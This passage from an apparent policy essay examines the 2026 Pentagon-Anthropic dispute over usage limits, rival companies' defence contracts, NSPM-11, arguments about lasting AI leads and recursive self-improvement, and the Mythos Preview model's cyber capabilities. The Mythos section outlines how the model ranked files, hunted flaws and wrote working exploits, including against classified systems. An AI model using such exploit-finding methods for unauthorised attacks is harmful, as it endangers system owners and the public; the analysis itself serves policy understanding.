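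The timing doesn't show whether the Pentagon was reacting to the contract dispute or to public criticism, because Amodei rejected the contract and criticised the Pentagon's demand in the same public statement. Michael's memorandum of 2 March is better evidence, and it cites both the company's insistence on its terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon would probably have dropped Claude over the contract alone, but it is much less clear that it would also have tried to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor.

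On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and Catholic theologians supported the request, as Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports.

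The request was still pending in the latest coverage, from 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to grant the request because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. Until the judges decide, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling remains in effect against the wider measures.

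### The best case for each side

Soldiers plan around their tools, so a tool that might fail because its maker disapproves of a mission puts them in danger. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but they have no such power over a software company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that a company can't expect to be part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". AFPI filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case.

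Anthropic's two limits would also need constant interpretation. An analyst looking for a spy ring in purchased phone records has to search through the records of many innocent people. The Pentagon's lawyers and Anthropic might well disagree about when this becomes mass surveillance, and the company would usually lack the classified facts needed to judge.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms, but weaker reasons for the designation. The Pentagon could have ended the contract instead, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Katsas answered that contractors were using Claude too, and that Hegseth preferred "a clean break" to an inquiry into every use. That can justify removing Claude from military systems, but not forbidding a contractor to use it for unrelated civilian work.

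Anthropic's best argument is that a promise to obey the law protects people only as far as the law does. Congress wrote the main surveillance statutes before software could read everything an agency collects, and the main American limits on autonomous weapons are policies that the Pentagon can change. The company also knows how its models fail. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals were based on that knowledge and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations.

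The free-speech argument has drawn support from people who don't necessarily share Anthropic's views on weapons. The appeals court received briefs from 149 former judges, the Cato Institute and several technology trade associations, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026), published by the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, criticises officials for "flimsy allegations" against businesses. If the government can punish a supplier for publicly explaining its product's dangers, other suppliers are likely to keep quiet about the dangers of their own products.

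Anthropic's limits would have given citizens only modest protection, because they were hard to enforce and a rival with fewer scruples could take over the work, as several soon did. A statute would protect citizens better because it would bind every agency, whichever model it used. Congress could regulate the use of purchased data or require a human decision before a weapon attacks people. No company would then need a veto, though enforcement would still depend on people with access to the secret records.

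### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the ban on Anthropic. The company said the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but not for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. It also said it would run its own safety filters and that the contract cited laws and policies as they stood at the time. That wording would protect against the rules being loosened later, but not against existing gaps. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans.

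In a message to his staff, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". He had just lost the customer to a competitor, so he was not neutral. Still, outsiders cannot easily assess OpenAI's assurances while the contract's oversight section remains redacted.

Google reached its agreement for classified work in April. According to press reports, it covers any lawful government purpose. The reported text says that the models are not meant for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions. If those reports are accurate, the wording on surveillance and weapons is closer to a statement of intent than to the restrictions Anthropic wanted.

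In late February, hundreds of employees of both companies signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to stand together and refuse the uses that Anthropic had refused. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. Neither the letter nor the brief stopped the agreements. The letter presumably called for joint refusal because staff at a single company have little leverage when the Pentagon can turn to a competitor.

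The Pentagon also wanted OpenAI's model to refuse less. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes an updated contract that calls for a version with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept obtained the contract through a lawsuit that sought only final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both parties on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded contract with the same version number.

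OpenAI says the text was an earlier draft and that it rejected the wording. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI's spokesman described the text as a draft "proposed by the Department", so it shows what the Pentagon wanted, but it is unclear from the public record what the final contract contains.

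The request may have had an ordinary purpose. A model that won't discuss explosives or disease is little use to a bomb-disposal unit or a public health agency. But "minimal" doesn't separate mistaken refusals from justified ones. On an isolated network, trained refusals are the developer's only limit that works without monitoring. A developer that removes most of them relies almost entirely on its customer's good conduct.

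### The June 2026 memorandum and the one it replaced

On 5 June, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which extended much of the Pentagon's position to all national security agencies. The policy has four pillars. "Adoption" means getting the most advanced models to staff quickly. "Adaptation" means adjusting commercial or open-source models from a range of suppliers, though agencies may develop their own where needed. "Assurance" covers testing and control. Under "accountability", agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and commanders and agency heads remain responsible for obeying these rules.

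The clause on vendor control comes under "assurance". It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, and that no one can disable, degrade or significantly change the system without the government's knowledge and approval.

Claude already met most of this test on classified networks, but the meaning of "prevent use" is unclear. If it refers only to technical means, a company could still forbid some uses in its contract, but if it includes contract terms, the clause rules out limits like Anthropic's. OpenAI's plan to run its own safety filters raises a similar question, since a filter that blocks a request prevents a use. Officials could approve the filter in advance, but the government would then decide what the filter may block.

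Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, for purposes such as testing or urgent operations, and must report each one to the White House. The instruction lets officials drop a supplier without calling it a security risk, so Anthropic may not get its military business back even if it wins its rehearing.

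The memorandum repealed and replaced National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. President Biden, who issued that memorandum in October 2024, had also wanted faster adoption but attached more detailed safeguards. A framework issued with his memorandum banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. It also banned removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

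For other high-impact uses, Biden's framework required agencies to assess the risks, test the system under realistic conditions, train its operators and guard against overreliance on its output. Each agency had to keep an inventory of these uses and appoint a chief AI officer and a governance board. The 2024 memorandum also made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the main contact for developers who volunteered their models for safety testing. Officials could waive some of the required safeguards, and the old system also relied on agencies to do much of the enforcement themselves.

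Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from "cautious governance first" to "speed of adoption first". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Trump kept a general duty to test systems and obey the law, and he ordered officials to write a new governance policy within 90 days. But NSPM-11 contains no list of banned uses like Biden's, and its ban on "unlawful" surveillance leaves open the gap that worried Anthropic.

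Trump gave Hegseth the same 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09. He also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, so the public may never see some of the rules.

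## The argument that the leading state gains a lasting advantage

Officials and executives who expect a lead in AI to become a lasting advantage seldom spell out how a state would get from one to the other. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. A lead in models gives a state power that it can use.
2. The lead holds or grows.
3. The leader can use its power before rivals catch up.
4. The result outlasts their catching up.

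### What each version needs

A temporary edge requires only the first and third premises. The lead can close soon afterwards, and nothing has to remain of it.

A state that leads in AI can gain a lasting advantage in two ways. It can keep its lead indefinitely, or it can use a temporary lead to gain something that a rival can't undo by building an equally good model, such as alliances or control of a supply chain. People who argue for a lasting advantage often switch between these two claims without saying so, although evidence for one does little to support the other.

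The decisive version of the argument, in which the leader gains world domination in Bostrom's sense, requires all four premises in an extreme form. The leader would have to subdue or disarm every rival, including nuclear powers, while its lead lasted and before they reacted. Mateusz points out that China might attack first if it expected the United States to be close to such power.

| Version | Power the lead must give | How long the lead must last | What must remain afterwards |
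|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | Enough to win a battle or save time | One campaign | Nothing |
| Structural | Enough to make rivals avoid conflicts or accept worse terms | For good, or long enough to gain something lasting | Alliances, dependence or similar, if the lead closes |
| Decisive | Enough to dominate every rival at a cost the leader will accept | Until no rival can resist | The leader's control |

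Mateusz also separates the claim that some possible AI would give a state decisive power from the claim that the United States can build it soon, in present circumstances. Thought experiments about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, support only the first claim. Even a huge technological lead may not let a state impose its will. His example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age tools and have driven off every attempt at contact. Mateusz grants that no government has much to gain from subduing the island, which weakens the example, but it does show that what a leading state is willing to sacrifice matters as well as its technology.

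### Who makes the argument

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that the lead would be decisive. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and make years of progress in a short time, so he thought even a lead of a year or two could be as decisive as the technological gap between the American-led coalition and Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes similar ideas spreading among officials in the Biden administration. They came to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently.

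Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, gives a more cautious and detailed version of the argument. The company estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It argued that the United States could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by stopping chip smuggling, closing Chinese developers' access to foreign data centres and preventing distillation.

Anthropic expects the American advantage in chips to preserve the country's lead in AI. It cites an analysis that found that Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. A developer with more chips can run more experiments, find better algorithms and use the resulting models to help build the next ones. The company calls the result "a durable lead in AI itself".

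It also argues that a state can field a new capability "in weeks, not years". That timeline fits some tasks better than others. The National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview to look for software flaws in the same month that Anthropic released it to selected partners. But the Pentagon needed about six months to replace one chatbot with another in its existing software, and fielding a new drone or missile also requires factories.

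In Anthropic's hopeful scenario, China doesn't get the abilities that American models reach in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the interval to write the rules for AI, sell their systems abroad and strengthen their alliances, which adds to their lead. The company gives little evidence that rules written in 2028 would still bind China once it had equally good models. Its case for a lasting advantage therefore depends on customers and allies staying loyal after China's models catch up.

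Anthropic itself rejects the claim that a lead in AI would be decisive. It writes that calling the competition a race can give "the false impression that there is a finish line". It expects a continuing contest over the quality of models, their adoption at home, their sale abroad and each country's political stability. It also concedes that China could overcome a slight deficit in model quality by putting its models to use faster.

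The White House doesn't explain what would produce the "decisive and enduring" advantage it promises in its June memorandum. Its January paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), comes closest by comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution, when the industrialising countries began to grow much faster than the rest of the world. The comparison supports a structural advantage, since the gap between industrial and other countries lasted more than a century. But the United States and Germany caught up with Britain, which had industrialised first. The lasting gap was between countries that adopted the technology and those that didn't, and China is adopting AI.

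Several Trump officials do not expect AGI soon. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, calling the idea "a distraction". For David Sacks, who then led White House AI policy, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". This advantage would come from foreign customers' dependence on American chips and software. It requires neither superintelligence nor a growing lead in models, and a seller with good, cheap models could gain it even if a competitor's models were better.

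Chinese planners seem to hold a similar view. According to Transformer, China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and the country's broadest AI strategy doesn't mention AGI. The latest five-year plan mentions it only as something to explore.

Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, makes the strongest claim that a lead in AI would be permanent. Marc Thiessen (2026) quotes him in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column of 17 September. Brose argues that a country that fell behind in missiles during the Cold War could catch up by building them faster, but that AI that helps to build better AI may improve so quickly that a country that falls behind can never catch up. He says a lead lost in this way "is never recoverable".

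Chinese developers have been behind American ones for years. If Brose's claim that falling behind is permanent already held, the United States would have nothing to fear from them as long as it kept developing AI. Anyone who worries that China is close behind must therefore think either that this kind of self-improvement has not yet taken hold or that something else, such as copying, offsets it.

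Many of these people also have money at stake. Anduril sells autonomous weapons, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it wants to restrict. After publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and Transformer puts it at more than $1.5 billion. Transformer also reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". These interests are a reason to check each premise rather than just count the experts who endorse the conclusion, though they don't make the argument wrong.

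### What a lead in months amounts to

To quantify the premise that the lead holds or grows, suppose capability doubles every D months and a rival reaches each level L months after the leader. The leader has had L/D more doublings than the rival, so its capability is 2^(L/D) times the rival's.

METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's capability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks now double about every 3.6 months. METR's first estimate of the doubling time, in March 2025, was about seven months. The best public models now have time horizons of about 27 hours.

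| Lead | Ratio if capability doubles every 7 months | Ratio if it doubles every 3.6 months | Rival's time horizon when the leader's is 27 hours (3.6-month doubling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 | 2.7 hours |
| 24 months | 11 | 102 | 16 minutes |

The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would thus give American models a time horizon 10 to 100 times as long as that of China's models. A lead of a given length also matters more as progress speeds up, because halving the doubling time squares the ratio. This is the best reason to think a one-year lead matters more in AI than it did in, say, tank design.

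The ratio does not measure military power. A state whose models can handle tasks ten times as long does not get ten times as many missiles or analysts who are ten times as accurate. A 50 per cent success rate is also far too low for many military jobs. Unlike most of METR's tasks, most of a commander's decisions do not have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful.

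The ratio also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Using the square root of task length instead of task length itself would shrink a ratio of 100 to 10 for the same models. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rises by a number of points each year, so a lead on that index is measured in points rather than as a multiple. The lead in months is the same on every scale, so it is safer to quote. Estimating what those months are worth requires looking at particular weapons, networks and decisions.

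The military value of a lead in AI models depends as much on how quickly each side fields new technology as on the lead itself. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that a lead of a few months is effectively meaningless to armed forces because they take years to field new technology. This is only partly right. If both sides take 18 months to field a capability and one is seven months ahead in models, that side still has the capability to itself for seven months, only later. In general, the leader's time alone with a capability is its lead in models plus the rival's fielding time minus its own. If the leader took 18 months and the rival six, a leader seven months ahead in models would field the capability five months after its rival.

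### Steady growth and accelerating growth

If two countries' capabilities both grow exponentially, doubling every 3.6 months, the ratio between them and the gap in months stay constant. For the ratio to increase without outside help, the growth rate has to rise with capability, so that the leading country also grows faster.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay that the research group Forethought describes as speculative, considers this possibility for whole economies. Today, an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times the size if both grow at the same rate. AI that could do both mental and physical work might change that, because a country could turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output. Forethought models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting size of the economy, t is time and k sets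 the strength of the feedback.

Suppose one country's economy starts at 2 and another's at 1, and k is 0.05 per year. After five years the larger economy has grown to 4 and the smaller to 1.33, so the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 3. The ratio is 6 after eight years and 11 after nine. In year ten the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so the formula must stop being accurate well before then.

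Brose's claim leaves out a consequence of the same equation. After ten years, the smaller economy reaches a size of 2, where the larger one began, and then follows the same path. It stays ten years behind, however large the ratio between them becomes. This holds whenever growth depends only on a country's own level and both countries follow the same rule. A country that had fallen behind in self-improving AI would never catch up while the leader kept accelerating, but it would reach every capability after a fixed delay. If progress slowed near some natural limit, it would catch up completely.

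The time by which a rival trails the leader grows only if the leader has some other advantage, such as more chips. Anthropic's argument is stronger than Brose's in this respect, because it starts from China's shortage of chips and not just from the leader being ahead. Without such an advantage, the leader has to use that time to stop its rival or to gain something permanent.

Forethought considers several objections to its own model, including one about trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if growth depended on the size of a trading bloc, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought thinks a similar rise could take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies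 together already produce more than half.

No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on suppliers in many countries, and cutting those suppliers off would be expensive. Forethought thinks a leading state might accept a temporary fall in output, or separate its economy gradually, if it expected to dominate afterwards.

Forethought takes most seriously the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Workers in a German factory might use an American model to learn how to build better robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading, and it doubts that the United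 States is currently coordinated enough for that. It thinks an alliance that extends today's limits on chip exports is more likely.

Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth so dramatically. Its model also concerns total economic output, and a country's AI research could accelerate rapidly for years before its factories grew nearly as fast.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

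The version of the argument in which the lead keeps growing depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Developers already use AI for much of this work, but a lead grows by itself only if each improvement makes the next one come faster. If AI doubles researchers' productivity just once, progress speeds up and then continues at a steady pace.

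In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when that would happen. They define algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. Better algorithms can make further improvements easier to find, or harder if researchers have already found the easy ones. Better algorithms also produce more capable models, which help researchers find further improvements. The paper expresses the strength of each link in this loop as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1 per cent change in another.

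The loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. If that product plus the direct effect of algorithms on further discoveries is below 1, growth slows over time unless developers keep adding researchers and chips. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is above 1, growth accelerates by itself.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the direct effect is 0.5, a 1 per cent gain in algorithms makes models 0.8 per cent more capable, and a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.4 per cent. The sum is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.82, which is below 1, so the acceleration dies out. If models became more useful to researchers and the 0.4 rose to 0.7, the sum would be 1.06, which is above 1, and progress would keep accelerating. A modest change in how much AI helps researchers can therefore make a large difference in the long run.

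Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, but they believe it has been rising and don't rule out that it will reach 15 per cent soon. The estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which people often misjudge.

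Even a real acceleration might be short. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one free would halve the total cost, but the other process would then limit further progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect short "growth spurts" of this kind. Acceleration might also be narrow. AI might become very good at improving algorithms and other tasks with checkable answers, but not at the broader work that an economy or an army needs. A state could then have a rapidly growing lead on AI benchmarks but a much smaller lead in usable power.

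The most detailed outside evidence on a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

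METR's estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably helped start it in late 2025.

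Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The finding that progress has sped up is fairly solid, since two separate comparisons support it, but the estimate of how much of the speedup is due to AI is an informed guess.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads the October assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. On 10 November,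 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A doubling of speed doesn't show that the acceleration will compound. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence against an imminent slowdown, but researchers may not see a bottleneck until they reach it.

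A rise in code output can overstate how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in merged code, meaning code accepted into its working software. In July, Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to work out what this implied for the speed of research, and noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. If researchers spend half their time on coding and the other half on work that AI can't speed up, even instant coding would only double their output. A reader replying to Kwa said that AI let their team test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

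An industry can also appear to accelerate because its fastest-growing company makes up more of the total. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows this with revenue. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so their combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share does, even if neither company speeds up. METR's study avoids this problem by following one company over time.

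Anthropic's progress could double in speed even though METR's staff found none of the models' test designs useful, because AI can speed up coding a great deal while people still supply most of the new ideas. Progress is then faster but still depends on a limited number of good researchers.

Faster research widens a state's lead only if its rivals do not speed up as much. METR did not measure how quickly Chinese developers are improving, and Anthropic complains in its May paper that these developers use American models as research tools. The company explained its redactions to METR as removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes that competitors could still use what it has learned to move faster.

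## How a lead in AI could become military power

A better model gives a state power over a rival only when the state uses it to do something the rival can't match or stop. The state might use it for cyber attack and defence, intelligence and command, weapons research and production, speeding up economic growth, or disarming a nuclear opponent. The public evidence is by far the most direct for cyber operations, which need little equipment besides computers.

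### What Mythos Preview found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, mostly through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested the model. Testers isolated each program and its source code from the internet, then asked the model in about a paragraph to find a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could use. The model ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain one, and many copies then worked on different files. Each copy read the code, guessed where it might fail and ran the program to check. If the guess was right, it wrote a report with a demonstration attack. Another copy filtered out trivial findings.

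The model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that included this discovery cost less than $20,000 in total. With no human help after the first request, the model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an attack that gave anyone on the internet full control of certain servers.

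Anthropic's Mythos Preview improved most at writing exploits. The company's earlier model, Opus 4.6, produced two working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this work, and attributes the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A state that leads in general-purpose models may therefore get a cyber weapon without trying to build one.

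The model found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them, because Linux has several layers of protection. It succeeded only when it started with an ordinary account on the machine. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it, but no one was defending the network.

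### The test on classified systems

Senator Mark Warner told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June that Mythos had broken into almost all classified US systems, "not in weeks but in hours". He was arguing that developers should have to test frontier models before release. Social media users soon repeated his remark without that context, according to SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

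The Associated Press published a more modest account on 23 June, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). It cites an anonymous US official who said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies ran the test together as part of Project Glasswing. The model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

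Warner was passing on what the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him, and the official may have wanted to calm people. The official's account is safer to rely on because it distinguishes finding a flaw from breaking in. Even that account is striking, because these systems are among the best guarded in the country and a rival's systems presumably have similar flaws. But the government has not published how many systems the testers tried, how serious the flaws were or how much access the testers had.

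### From a flaw to a military effect

To gain a military advantage from a software flaw, an attacker has to obtain the target's software or study it from outside, find the flaw and write an exploit. The attacker must then reach the network, move through it unnoticed and cause damage at a useful moment. Models have greatly sped up the search for flaws and the writing of exploits. Carlini and colleagues report that a model took hours to write exploits that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. Reaching an isolated network is slower, because it may require a spy, a careless insider or a compromised supplier. Timing also matters, because switching off a radar for an hour is useless if no aircraft are ready to fly past it.

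Secret software flaws become less useful to an attacker over time. A flaw stops working on every machine whose owner installs the repair, and using it in an attack tends to reveal it to investigators. If defenders find and repair 5 per cent of an agency's remaining secret flaws each month, half of its stock is gone after about 14 months. If better models help defenders repair 10 per cent a month, half is gone in under seven. An intruder can offset some of this loss by using a flaw early to install a hidden way back in, which may survive the repair.

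Defenders search for the same flaws as attackers, but they also have the source code, have permission to test as often as they like, and can fix a program before anyone uses it. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run, but concede that attackers might gain more at first. Defense One reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, has warned that frontier AI could speed up both attack and defence.

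A better AI model can turn old software bugs that looked harmless into weapons, so the supply of usable flaws can grow even if programmers make no new mistakes. A scare in October showed this in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70 per cent of websites. Researchers had found several bugs in it in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so nobody fixed them. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that a team at the security firm Calif used AI this year to build working attacks from them. Repairs came out on 21 October, and some governments and companies took their websites offline while they installed them. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) quotes OpenAI, whose technology helped find the bugs, as saying that to its knowledge AI had found them before attackers did. The mass break-ins that people feared largely did not happen.

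The best evidence on who benefits comes from Mosk, who compared 13 large American firms with technology firms in China and Russia. The American firms all had early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, while Anthropic's terms exclude the Chinese and Russian firms. The American firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the excluded firms, and took no longer to repair them. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 per cent, but only because the firms disclosed more flaws. The number exploited did not change. This is good evidence that access helps defenders find flaws, but so far only weak evidence that it leaves attackers with fewer flaws to exploit.

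### The slow work of repair

Small organisations struggle more with repairs than the firms Mosk studied. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 2 November Anthropic had counted 37,966 candidate flaws found through Glasswing, but its public register listed only 217 as fixed. People have to check the candidates, and in October Anthropic said it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports and examined 34. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor ones.

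A published patch can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new code shows where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working attacks for more than half of them. Users need to install a patch before attackers exploit the flaw, but many companies take weeks or months to do so (Alspach 2026, *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*).

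The number of software vulnerabilities that need repair has surged. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that organisations had publicly disclosed more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by 13 November, over twice the total for 2025. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, sees signs that the surge has peaked. Hurried repairs can also cause damage. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the NSA's internal classified network was disrupted for three days in November after staff patched PHP on it. Officials said no attacker was involved.

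A state gains power over a rival only if the rival's systems stay easier to break into than its own. Mosk warns that restricted access creates such an imbalance between countries. But when an American company patches a product, foreign customers can install the patch too. An agency that keeps a flaw secret to use in attacks also leaves its own side's copies of the software exposed.

The advantage also depends on rivals having nothing comparable. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the US government that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", though they had a reason to play down the difference because they were asking the government to lift its restrictions on the models. In a government test of exploit writing cited by Mosk, Mythos Preview scored 57 and OpenAI's best public model at the time scored 41, which is a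 clear lead but not one that leaves competitors helpless.

### Faster intelligence and decisions

A state with better models could sort its intelligence faster, notice an enemy's movements sooner and give orders before the enemy had moved again. It could also read far more of what it collects, which might matter as much in negotiations as in a war, because both sides in a crisis want to know what the other will accept.

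American officers used language models in this way in the Iran campaign, but nobody has published a separate measure of what the models contributed. The striking results from the 18th Airborne Corps exercises came mostly from older software.

Weapons and human judgement soon limit what a force gains from finding targets faster. If it can strike 340 targets a day, the average in Iran, a system that finds 3,000 a day will not increase the number of strikes. The longer list may improve the choice of targets if officers have time to check them. If they skip the checks to keep up, they will hit the wrong buildings more often.

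Opponents can also adapt to an intelligence advantage. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its submarines, and Allied codebreakers could not read most of the submarines' messages for about ten months. An army that knows its opponent is using a model to analyze intercepted radio messages and satellite images can send fewer messages, build decoys and plant false reports.

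### Designing and building weapons

The most dramatic way a lead in AI could become military power is through a sudden breakthrough. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Jim Mitre, a vice president of the research organisation RAND, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence might give the first state to have it an advantage through a "decisive wonder weapon". Mitre (2025) listed wonder weapons first among the problems he presented to the senators in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million of the best human programmers, and said that such a model could upset the balance between cyber attack and defence.

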